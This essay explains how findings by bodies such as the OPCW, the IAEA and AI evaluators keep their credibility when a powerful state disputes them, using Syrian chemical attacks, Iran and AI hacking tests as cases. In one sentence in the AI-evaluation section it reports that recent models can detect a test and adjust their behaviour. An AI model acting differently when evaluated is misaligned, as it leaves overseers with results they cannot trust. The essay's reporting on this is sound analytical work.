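# Keeping technical AI safety findings credible when a powerful state disputes them

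## Technical findings, the bodies that make them and the states that dispute them

A finding is the stated conclusion of a technical investigation. For example, a laboratory may report that a soil sample contains nerve agent, a nuclear inspector may report that a country's uranium does not match its records, or a testing team may report that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can break into a computer network. Most findings are not disputed. But some implicate or embarrass a government, which then says they are false, biased or invented.

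An organized challenge is a sustained effort by a government to discredit a finding. A powerful government can keep one up for years, using the diplomats, broadcasters and scientists on its payroll. It is aimed mainly at the uncommitted audience, the states and people who have not decided whom to believe and whom evidence could still persuade. They have reason to be careful, since investigators make mistakes and governments of all kinds attack findings they dislike. In March 2003 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was wrong about Iraq, where the agency's inspectors had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. The United States invaded within days, and the survey team it sent in afterwards found none either.

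### Measurement, interpretation and attribution

Investigators usually build a finding in stages. They measure something, interpret the measurement, and sometimes make an attribution, which is a conclusion about who was responsible.

The attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 shows how much inference can separate a laboratory measurement from a conclusion about who was responsible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague that polices the ban on chemical weapons, spent almost two years investigating who carried out the attack, and its investigators published their answer in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). Two laboratories working independently had measured 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust from the inside of a yellow gas cylinder found at the scene. Rust from the cylinder's neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per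 gram, and rust from further down the body contained 0.2 and 0.3. Rust that forms naturally in inland countryside contains almost no chloride.

Those figures are the measurement. The investigators interpreted them as the trace of chlorine that had been in the cylinder and escaped through its broken top. They also relied on the colour of the brass valve, the symptoms of the injured, and a chlorinated compound in the paint that was 21 times more concentrated at the neck than on the body. From this evidence they concluded that someone had used the cylinder as a chemical weapon. They then attributed the attack to the Syrian Arab Air Force, concluding that one of its helicopters, under the control of a unit known as the Tiger Forces, had taken off from Hama Airbase and dropped the cylinder into a valley, where the gas injured 35 people whom the team could name. The rust analysis could not show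 who dropped the cylinder, so the team used witnesses, documents, satellite images and military specialists for the attribution.

A government can dispute any one of these layers without disputing the others. It can challenge the measurement by alleging contaminated samples or a careless laboratory. It can challenge the interpretation by accepting every number but saying that someone staged the scene. The OPCW team considered this, including the possibility that somebody had brought a spent cylinder from an earlier strike, in which case the chloride would be genuine but the conclusion wrong. A government can also challenge the attribution by conceding the attack and blaming somebody else. Syria's former government argued from motive as well, with its ambassador saying that using chlorine in an open valley would have been militarily futile. At one stage of the war, the whole dispute was about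 attribution. An article on the Indian news site SabrangIndia, *Use of chemical weapons in Syria no longer in doubt; whodunnit is*, described the Russian and Syrian governments as accepting that somebody had used banned chemicals and disagreeing only about who.

Because the layers rest on different evidence, a careful reader may accept the chloride readings and withhold judgement on the helicopter. But if the samples turn out to be worthless, much of what was concluded from them loses its support.

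### The OPCW and the IAEA

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its investigators name a culprit only in some kinds of investigation. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), investigators acting under Article IX of the convention examine whether a member state has used a chemical weapon, while those acting under Article X, which covers help for states under attack, need not identify who was responsible.

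The OPCW divided the work in the same way for Syria. In April 2014 its director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission to determine whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but its mandate does not include identifying who used them. The mission's experts interview casualties and doctors, collect samples and split them among designated laboratories. These are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved, after repeated tests, to analyse real samples. By April 2024, according to the OPCW's own summary, the mission had investigated 74 alleged incidents and found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 20, 14 of them involving chlorine. In February 2024 the OPCW (2024) announced that the mission had found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that a chemical attack reported by the Syrian government had taken place in the Damascus district of Al-Yarmouk.

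The Investigation and Identification Team, which member states created in June 2018, names those responsible. It investigates only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission has already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and it has no authority to rule that a state has broken the convention. It sends its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and governments decide what to do next. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), an advocacy group, counts six attacks that the team has attributed to the forces of former president Bashar al-Assad, including the much-disputed one at Douma in 2018. The team has also blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard attack on the town of Marea in 2015.

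The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, works mostly with quantities. Its inspectors count and measure the nuclear material that a state has declared, install seals and cameras, and return to check. Together these give continuity of knowledge, the agency's term for unbroken assurance about where the material is. The inspectors' results go through the director-general, Rafael Grossi, to a Board of Governors of 35 countries. The Board's members are diplomats, and they decide whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

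Iran is a case where inspectors can no longer measure what is in dispute. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors have had no access to those sites since the United States and Israel bombed them in June 2025. Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over that stock. Nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium, which is serious but is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

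Iran contests the blame for the interruption. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. Earlier that month, the government had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

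### Who makes findings about AI

Findings about AI come mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The testers set a task, define success, run the model on the task many times and count the successes. They need many runs because a model doesn't do the same thing each time it is given the same task.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has built simulated computer networks to test how well AI models can hack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to get through. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives scores that the institute released earlier in 2026. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version. With so few attempts, two equally able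 versions would differ by at least this much by chance more than a third of the time (37% by Fisher's exact test), so the scores show that both versions can complete the attack but not which is better at it.

Whether the count means danger to real companies depends on how closely the simulation resembles a defended network. Low scores need interpreting too, because recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

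As of late 2026, several kinds of organization produce technical findings on AI safety. The British institute tests models from named companies and publishes the results; Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports its assessment of a model from the US company OpenAI. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which in 2025 published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems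 perform. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still issues guidance, and through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring how much ability people gain from AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

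Developers test their own models as well. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope users had authorised. Outside firms do some of the same testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. It reported that Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top class.

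The independence of such firms is contentious. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked. That leaves out the government institutes, but it fairly describes much of the published evidence.

### Plans for international verification

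No international body has inspectors with the right to enter a data centre and test the models there. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, and only the IAEA, which he included as an analogy, had treaty-based inspection.

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to check on one another under a future agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres. They also propose a mutually verified data centre, which all parties would have examined and would trust, where they could run sensitive computations without exposing one another's secrets. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort.

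*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely separate checks, so that anyone who evades one must still evade the others. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices, which either intercept data passing between chips or record physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three could begin soonest, because nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology the others need.

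In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in. They also discuss how to show that the model being tested is the same one the developer trained or deployed, which matters directly when an evaluation is disputed. Secure hardware could help, though existing chips may not hold out against a well-funded state. They add that the science of evaluation is itself at an early stage.

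All of these plans assume some cooperation from the state under inspection, but a government mounting an organized challenge has often withdrawn it.

### What a state can do that a critic cannot

A state can publish a rebuttal, as a sceptical professor can, but it can also refuse investigators access. Syria kept the OPCW's attribution team out of the country until Assad fell in December 2024, and the team received its first cooperation from Syrian authorities the following year. The Fact-Finding Mission resumed work inside Syria in November 2025, according to an OPCW progress report (2026). Refusal can benefit the state in two ways, because the investigators lose evidence and the state can later complain that they never visited the site. The team investigating Kafr Zeita never visited the site. By the time the country opened to it, security and logistics were obstacles, and it judged that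 a visit so many years later would have added little.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. From 2015, a joint team of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons worked to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in October and November 2017, and the team closed.

States can also target the officials who lead these bodies. In 2002 the United States, alleging mismanagement, won a vote of OPCW member states to dismiss the director-general, José Bustani. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A government needs no such vote when it owns the evaluator. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials cut political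 interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The story was about census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department.

States can also try to hack the bodies that make the findings. The Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers in April 2018 after catching them near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. Russia denied any such operation.

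Governments also employ scientists and can pay others, so they can usually produce a competing technical report, and state media can repeat the official version for as long as it is useful. None of this settles who is right. For example, Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, carried Najafi's argument about cause and effect, and the bombing did come before the inspectors lost access to the bombed sites.

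### The State A example

Suppose a multinational team of evaluators reports that a model built in State A, a major power, completed a simulated network intrusion in 14 of 20 runs, and State A calls the test rigged.

The score is 70%. Even if nothing went wrong, 20 independent runs give a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of about 48% to 85% for the model's underlying success rate. That is enough to show that the model can do the task, but not that it is better at it than a model that scored 11 out of 20. "Rigged" could refer to any layer of the finding, and answering State A would take different evidence for each layer.

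| Layer | What the team concludes | What State A may reply |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The model reached the goal in 14 of 20 runs | The team gave it hints, left out failed runs or tested some other model |
| Interpretation | The model could break into a real company's network without human help | The simulated network was easier than any real one |
| Attribution | The developer in State A released a model with this ability | Somebody outside State A altered the model after its release |

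Whether outsiders can repeat the test also depends on how the developer released the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its numerical parameters, anyone with the hardware can run the test again, and State A cannot recall the copies. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can close the team's accounts or change the model overnight, and those 20 runs may be the only ones outsiders ever get.

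## What makes a disputed finding credible

When State A calls the evaluators' test rigged, a foreign ministry that has not taken sides has to decide whether to believe the evaluators. People who call a finding "credible" may mean that it is true, that the evidence outsiders can see gives them good reason to accept it, that people in fact believe it, or that it has consequences, such as sanctions or the withdrawal of an AI model from a market.

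A finding's truth, its credibility and its effect on what governments do often don't go together. A laboratory that guesses will sometimes be right, but nobody should take its word. A careful laboratory with a false-alarm rate of 1% will occasionally publish a false finding that deserved belief when it came out. The IAEA's finding on Iraq in 2003 was true, and the war went ahead anyway. In *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation* (2021), the arms-control specialist Mallory Stewart complained that experts had repeatedly confirmed the Syrian government's chemical attacks while the international community as a whole had imposed no consequences.

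Investigators have more control over whether a finding deserves belief than over whether people believe it or act on it. They can seal their samples, explain their methods and ask a second team to repeat the measurement. Whether people believe the result also depends on their earlier views and whom they trust, and the consequences depend on votes, trade and alliances. A Security Council veto does not by itself mean that the procedure failed, and good publicity does not make a finding sounder.

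### Choosing between rival experts

Most diplomats cannot check a sarin analysis or judge the design of an AI evaluation. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone in that position could reasonably trust one expert over a rival. He examined five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and their track records. Each corresponds roughly to something an investigating body can do.

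Goldman calls many of the statements in an expert's argument esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. But a layperson can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and can treat this as a sign that the first has greater expertise. Openness about method and a right of reply for the accused state make this comparison possible. If the evaluators publish the records of all 20 runs, State A can point to any run in which somebody gave the model a hint, and if it never does, that counts against it. Goldman warns that polished debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and a powerful state has the money to hire many of both.

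Replication, in which a separate team repeats the measurement, is meant to establish agreement among experts. But the number of experts who agree can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to show when a second expert's agreement adds weight. Once the first expert has endorsed a claim, the second must be more likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false. A second expert who would endorse it 80% of the time in either case adds nothing, even though that expert doesn't always follow the first.

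AI agents can have the same problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time, even under a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material. Ten AI reviewers who have all read the same summary of an evaluation therefore provide closer to one independent review than ten.

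A layperson can also ask how other experts rate the people making the claim. Peer review and the OPCW's system of designated laboratories both provide such ratings. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because certifying authorities pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the authorities accept. This kind of check will miss a mistake that a whole field shares.

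On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could have happened without anyone lying, since companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs, but a reader could still learn something from the sponsor alone. Rules about who funds an investigating body and who appoints its staff address this worry. In disputes between states, however, both sides usually have an interest in the answer, so comparing their interests doesn't help much in deciding which to believe.

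Goldman thinks that track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can check a prediction that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Control samples, whose contents the organizer knows and which are mixed in with the real samples, produce the same kind of evidence without the wait. A diplomat who knows no chemistry can count how many of them the laboratory got right. Attributions are much harder to score, because independent proof of who dropped a gas cylinder seldom turns up later.

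Chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held a piece of evidence and when, fits a comparison Goldman draws with eyewitnesses, though it does not fit neatly under any of the five. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene. Similarly, outsiders can use a custody record to check that a laboratory examined the right sample.

Goldman describes his conclusion as "decidedly mixed", since laypeople often lack the evidence they would need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on the problem. That pessimism is more justified for a juror than for a government, because a foreign ministry can become less of a layperson by hiring its own chemists, asking for part of a sample or sending an observer. Small states with few scientists are closer to the juror's position.

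### The arithmetic of suspicion

The most damaging charge against a technical body is often that somebody controls it. In 2023 the IAEA reviewed Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the sea. Before the agency's report appeared, *GT survey*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, carried a suggestion that Japan had used political donations to influence the review. The agency concluded that the plan met international safety standards, and Japan denied pressing it for a favourable report, according to The Star's *Japan defends neutrality of IAEA report on Fukushima* (2023).

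This is an accusation of capture. A captured body is controlled by someone with a stake in its findings, so it would report the same result whatever the facts. A short calculation shows how much even the possibility of capture reduces a finding's credibility.

Suppose a body reports that a state has violated an agreement. Let s be the chance that an honest body reports a violation when there is one, and f the chance that it reports one when there is none. Let c be the chance that the body is a captured one, which reports a violation regardless. If there really is a violation, the chance of seeing this report is c + (1 − c)s. If there is none, the chance is c + (1 − c)f. By Bayes' theorem, the report multiplies the odds of a violation by the ratio of the two:

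[c + (1 − c)s] / [c + (1 − c)f]

The table below sets s at 0.9 throughout. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured c for the OPCW, the IAEA or any AI evaluator. The last two columns show how sure a reader who started at 50% or 10% should be after the report.

| Chance of capture (c) | False-alarm rate (f) | Odds multiplied by | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
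| 0 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 45 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 89% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 9.0 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 65% | 17% |

If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the body has been captured, its report loses about nine-tenths of its force, measured by how much it multiplies the reader's odds that the finding is true. Better laboratory work then barely helps. Cutting the body's false-alarm rate tenfold raises the multiplier only from 8.3 to 9.0, because nearly all the false reports the reader has to worry about would come from capture rather than honest mistakes. However good the instruments are, the multiplier can never exceed 1/c, where c is the suspected chance of capture, so the limit here is 10. Cutting the suspicion from 10% to 1% instead raises the multiplier to 45.

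A second body can help a great deal if it reports the same violation and both its capture and its honest mistakes are independent of the first body's. The combined multiplier is then about 70 (8.3 × 8.3). If the same government would control both bodies or neither, the second report adds nothing, and the multiplier stays at about 8.3. Goldman's example of a guru and his followers illustrates the same point.

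Further agreement can even lower confidence in a finding. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the effect for police line-ups. It starts from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and takes witness error rates from experiments with simulated crimes. It then adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could justify 95% certainty of guilt. Because honest witnesses make mistakes, a long run of perfect agreement increasingly suggests a biased line-up. The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant unanimously condemned to death by the judges went free.

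The capture formula behaves the same way. With c at 0.1, if ten bodies share a single capture risk and all report a violation, the odds that it occurred rise by a factor of about 4, but with twenty bodies the factor is only about 2. This is because captured bodies would always agree, whereas honest bodies that each miss one violation in ten would all report the same one only about 35% of the time if there were ten of them, and about 12% if there were twenty. A finding on which some investigators visibly disagreed may therefore deserve more belief than a unanimous one, provided the dissent shows that they were free to disagree.

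A finding is also more credible when it goes against the interest of the government suspected of controlling its source. China opposed the Fukushima release, so anyone who suspected its government of controlling Chinese laboratories would expect them to find dangerous contamination. But *IAEA confirms Fukushima water safety*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that a laboratory in China was among those whose measurements agreed with the IAEA's and Japan's. In the formula, a body that reports against its supposed controller's interest cannot be captured, so c drops out and the report keeps its full weight. The IAEA gained some credibility this way in 2003, when it contradicted the United States about Iraq.

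### Audiences with motives

The formula describes a reader who only wants to know the truth, but many readers have other interests. A government that buys its oil from the accused state may prefer not to know. It can raise its estimate of c whenever a finding is inconvenient, and no procedure will stop it. This is a reason for investigators to focus on uncommitted readers, since better evidence won't persuade the rest.

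Outsiders, though, can't easily tell a motive from an honest inference. A reader with no stake in the dispute might think, before any report, that there is only a 1% chance of a violation. If the body then reports one, with c at 0.1 and the same error rates as before, this reader should think it about 85% likely that the body is captured. A reader who started at 50% should think it only about 20% likely. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, and they now disagree about the investigators as well as the facts.

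Chaudoin and Lim (2025) found something similar with real people in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*. In October 2024, they surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, which side firmly with neither the West nor its adversaries. A control group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes. For a third group, the accuser was instead the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for such crimes. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes in Ukraine.

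The accusation from the United States backfired, lowering the average rating. It fell most, by 4.4 points, among people who distrusted the United States and already thought Russia guilty. The ICC's accusation had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed between groups. Belief rose by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, and fell by 3.0 points among those who distrusted the court and had thought Russia guilty. Neither shift was statistically significant by itself at the 5% level, but the difference between them was (p < 0.01).

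The accusations also affected trust in the accusers, which fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale for the United States and rose for the ICC. People who doubted Russia's guilt were more likely to lower their trust in the accuser, as the calculation above would predict.

The capture formula cannot explain the backlash. As long as an honest body does better than chance, the multiplier never falls below 1, so a report of a violation can be worthless but can never make a violation seem less likely. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, people can believe that a source is wrong more often than right. They keep a mental tally of how often it has been right and wrong, and multiply the odds of guilt by the ratio of right to wrong. Someone who thinks the source is right only 40% of the time multiplies the odds by two-thirds, so a 60% belief in guilt drops to 50% when that source makes the accusation.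 With such an audience, the accuser would do better to stay silent than to publish even a well-documented report.

### Manufactured doubt

A government under accusation only has to create doubt, not persuade anyone of its own version of events. The tobacco industry understood this by 1969, when an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later traced how a small group of scientists helped to keep up doubt about smoking and then about acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change.

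The formula shows why it is so much easier to create doubt than to persuade. If a state starts out 50% sure of a violation and will support sanctions only once it is 95% sure, then with s at 0.9 and f at 0.01, a suspicion of just under 4% that the inspectors are captured is enough to keep it below 95%. The accused government therefore only has to make capture seem slightly possible, without proving that anyone controls the inspectors.

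The challenger benefits if the idea has some basis. Those who denied the Syrian attacks claimed that rebels were faking them to draw Western powers into the war. New Lines Magazine's *The echo chamber of Syrian chemical weapons conspiracy theorists* says these claims lack credible evidence, but notes that the deniers could point to confirmed deceptions in earlier wars. People who remembered these had a fair reason to start with a higher c. Unfortunately, this hurt the OPCW's credibility, although it had no part in those deceptions.

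The competing stories don't have to agree. Stewart describes how Syrian, Russian and Iranian outlets and diplomats helped spread fraudulent video footage, manufactured testimony and allegations that child actors had played the victims, alongside conflicting accounts of the attacks. Li's *Riding on the tide*, written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, records a new wave of false claims and images that spread through the Chinese-speaking world when Japan began releasing the Fukushima water in August 2023. An audience that hears ten incompatible accounts may stop weighing them and conclude that no source deserves trust, an attitude that the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism. The capture formula has no term for this because it assumes that people are still paying attention to the report.

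### Stewart's case for openness and relationships

When Stewart wrote her essay, she ran the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Her proposal starts from how individuals come to trust one another. They trust people they know, people who explain how they reached a conclusion and people who admit mistakes, and they tend to trust whoever their friends trust. So she wants inspectors to build relationships with the broader international community, which knows very little about their work. She also wants them to disclose their possible biases, share as much of the underlying information as they can, and correct errors openly while explaining how they will avoid repeating them. Her center brought together experts from different countries, especially countries that are not traditional allies, to do joint research and develop ways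 of verifying treaties.

The IAEA has tried something similar at Fukushima. By agreement with Japan, it invited scientists from China and other countries to collect seawater samples near the plant alongside its own experts. The IAEA quoted Grossi, its director-general, as saying that Japan was increasing "transparency, understanding, and trust, particularly in the region".

In the formula, Stewart is trying to lower c, which is the right term to target. But some parts of her programme are better evidence of honesty than others. A captured body can hold friendly workshops as easily as an honest one, so friendship alone may lead people to believe a finding more than they should. It is harder for a captured body to open its raw data to hostile experts or let a rival's scientists take their own samples, because either could expose it. Admitting errors is also risky, because an accused government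 will quote the admission for years, but a careful reader will have less trust in a body that never admits any.

Stewart acknowledges that her steps "will certainly not solve the problem of disinformation" and that states will go on shielding themselves and their allies. She also concedes that Russia's veto might have prevented any accountability for Syria even without disinformation. She answers that the world has overcome such obstacles before, citing the UN's March 2016 sanctions on North Korea. That comparison is weak because China and Russia voted for those sanctions, so there was no veto to overcome. The Syrian case therefore cannot show how much of the inaction came from doubt and how much from the veto.

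### Experiments on denials and rebuttals

Only a few experiments have tested what happens when an international body reports something and the accused state denies it. The closest is in *Smoke and Mirrors* by Morse and Pratt (2025), who gave about 2,800 American adults two scenarios in September 2024. Both were set five years in the future, one about an unnamed country that may have invaded its neighbour and the other about a government rounding up members of opposition groups. Some participants read that the government declined to comment, and others read that it denied the allegation. In the invasion scenario, the government's denial blamed separatists. Some of the participants who saw that denial then read that, according to a UN expert body, physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the invasion.

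Compared with no comment, the denial lowered people's certainty that the government was responsible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered their willingness to punish the government by 0.16, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The UN rebuttal cancelled all of the drop in willingness to punish. Because this result concerns punishment, it is only indirect evidence that the rebuttal restored belief, though that is the most likely explanation.

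Morse and Pratt also told some participants that the UN had faced criticism for bias. If suspicion matters as much as the formula implies, this should have weakened the rebuttal of a denial, but they detected no difference. One sentence may not have changed anyone's opinion of the UN, whereas a real campaign repeats the charge for years. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects.

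In another version of the invasion story, the government admitted the attack but said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Across both scenarios, excuses of this kind had no significant effect on certainty about what had happened, but they reduced willingness to punish by 0.28, more than the denials did. The UN's reply reversed only part of that reduction. An accused state can therefore escape punishment by justifying its actions, even when investigators have fully convinced people of the facts.

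The pattern was similar among 285 government officials whom Morse and Pratt recruited through LinkedIn. Denials seemed to sway officials from the Global South but not those from the Global North. That difference would matter a lot in an OPCW vote, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Only about 2% of the people they contacted took part, and more than half of the final sample worked for the United States. In both groups, participants also judged an unnamed country after a single exchange of statements, without existing loyalties or a state broadcaster repeating the denial.

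Other experiments suggest that the messenger matters. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports a survey experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries, in which statements by national governments and civil society organizations changed people's views of an international body's legitimacy more than the body's own statements did. A reputation for expertise may not help much with the general public. In *How can international organizations shape public opinion*, which covered policies on deforestation and refugees, UN endorsements shifted Americans' opinions more than endorsements by organizations known for their expertise.

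These two studies measured legitimacy and support for policies, so they are only loosely relevant to whether people believe a laboratory result. Still, they suggest that a technical body under attack may gain more if governments and organizations that the audience already trusts defend it than if it issues another statement itself. A badly chosen defender could do harm, as the United States did when Chaudoin and Lim's participants read its accusation against Russia.

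## Chain of custody for samples, nuclear material and AI models

A government can accept a laboratory's chemistry and still dispute the result by saying that the sample came from somewhere else, or that somebody tampered with it on the way. Investigators answer this claim with the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and how they prevented tampering.

### Following one sample from Ghouta

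On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate other allegations. On 26 August it reached the suburb of Moadamiyah and began collecting evidence itself. The team's report, published that September (United Nations 2013), gives enough detail to trace a single sample.

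Before the visit, the team's chemists soaked wipes in analysis-grade solvent, sealed them in clean vials and filmed themselves doing it, because a dirty wipe could produce a false positive wherever it was used. They also set aside unused wipes and solvent to send for analysis with the real samples.

At 16:16 an inspector took soil from an impact point at a house. Colleagues witnessed and recorded the collection, and the team logged the date, time, a description and a sample number, 01SLS. The numbers in the published results restart each day, so a reader also needs the date to tell samples apart. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until they reached the team's office, where staff documented, packed and sealed them for the journey. On 31 August the team handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, while representatives of the Syrian government watched.

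The laboratory staff checked that the seals were intact before breaking them. They divided the samples into representative portions, resealed them and sent them to two designated laboratories, with receipts for every transfer. If someone accuses one laboratory of contaminating its portion, the accusation does not apply to the other portion. Investigators can also keep a portion for later tests. In another Syrian investigation, the OPCW (2017) left samples in joint custody at a government laboratory in Barzah, so neither side should be able to open them alone.

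Neither laboratory found sarin or related chemicals on the unused wipes or in the unused solvent. In 01SLS, both found DIMP, a chemical that forms when people make sarin or when heat breaks it down, but neither found sarin. Neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 samples from Moadamiyah, although each found signs of exposure in at least 14 of the 15 blood samples from there. In the suburbs of Zamalka and Ein Tarma, one laboratory found sarin in all 17 samples and the other in 10. The custody record makes a swap of vials an unlikely explanation for the difference between the suburbs, but it can't be used to identify the actual cause.

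The team had much less control over what happened before it arrived. It had two hours in Moadamiyah and five and a half in the other suburbs, and on the first day a sniper fired on its convoy. It depended on a local opposition leader for its security and movements. Local doctors chose 80 survivors, and the team selected 36 of them to examine. Other people had already walked over the sites and handled fragments. During the visit, some people arrived carrying suspected munitions, and the inspectors wrote that potential evidence was "being moved and possibly manipulated".

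Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked Sellström in the Security Council about the chain of custody and how the inspectors knew that the people whose blood they tested had been in the area during the attack. Diplomats told reporters that Sellström answered without difficulty (The Moscow Times, 2013). Russia went on disputing who had fired the rockets, which Sellström's team had no mandate to decide.

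The team would not rely on a sample unless it could verify the chain of custody itself. Its final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), shows that it applied this rule to governments on both sides. Russian investigators had collected samples at Khan Al Asal, where the Syrian government accused rebels of a chemical attack. France had results from Saraqueb, where a source close to the opposition blamed a helicopter. Both countries reported sarin, but the team set both reports aside because it could not verify the samples' chain of custody. It still concluded that somebody had used chemical weapons in both places. For Khan Al Asal it relied on interviews and medical records, and for Saraqueb on an autopsy that its own members had watched.

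At Khan Al Asal the team also tried to make up for a missing chain of custody. It took blood from two survivors so that DNA tests could show whether older blood samples, which it expected to receive from the Syrian government, came from them. The government could not recover the older samples, so the team could not make the comparison.

### Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria outside the government's control. Within a day, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission sent an advance party to a neighbouring country where some of the casualties had gone. It did not send the party to the town itself because it judged the town too dangerous and had no permission for an immediate visit.

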